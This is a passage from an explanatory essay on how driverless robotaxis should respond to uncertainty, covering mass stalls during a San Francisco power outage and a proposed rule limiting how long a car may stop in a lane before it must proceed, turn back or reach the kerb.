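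The main argument against having cars stop when in doubt is that many may stop at once. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said after the power cut, in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. One confused human driver holds up one street, but cars that run the same software tend to be in doubt for the same reason at the same moment, and then they compete for help from the same remote employees. Well before the power cut, in the months leading up to August 2023, officials documented dozens of cases in the city in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic.

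Where the car stops also matters. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that they would not add to the congestion. A rule that only requires a car to stop does not distinguish between parking at the kerb and stopping in a junction, where the car would block an ambulance.

How a driverless car should respond to doubt depends largely on whether the doubt will go away while it waits. A school bus usually turns off its lights and leaves within a minute or two, so waiting protects children and delays the car only briefly. At a dark traffic light, the power may be out for hours, so the car gains little by waiting once the other drivers have taken their turns. In front of a flooded road, it should turn round if it can. A single default response will therefore be wrong in some cases.

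The car could still stop first, provided that the rules require a further action. A fallback that only brakes, like the ground robot's override, does not guarantee that the car will arrive. A stronger rule would let the car stop in a traffic lane for at most, say, two minutes. It would then have to proceed, turn back or reach the kerb, and if it could do none of these, a person would have to be on the way. Because the rule sets a deadline, an inspector could check compliance from the car's log. The operator would also have to show that it has enough staff to respond if the whole fleet needs help at once. In Britain, the regulations for licensed operators could include both requirements.
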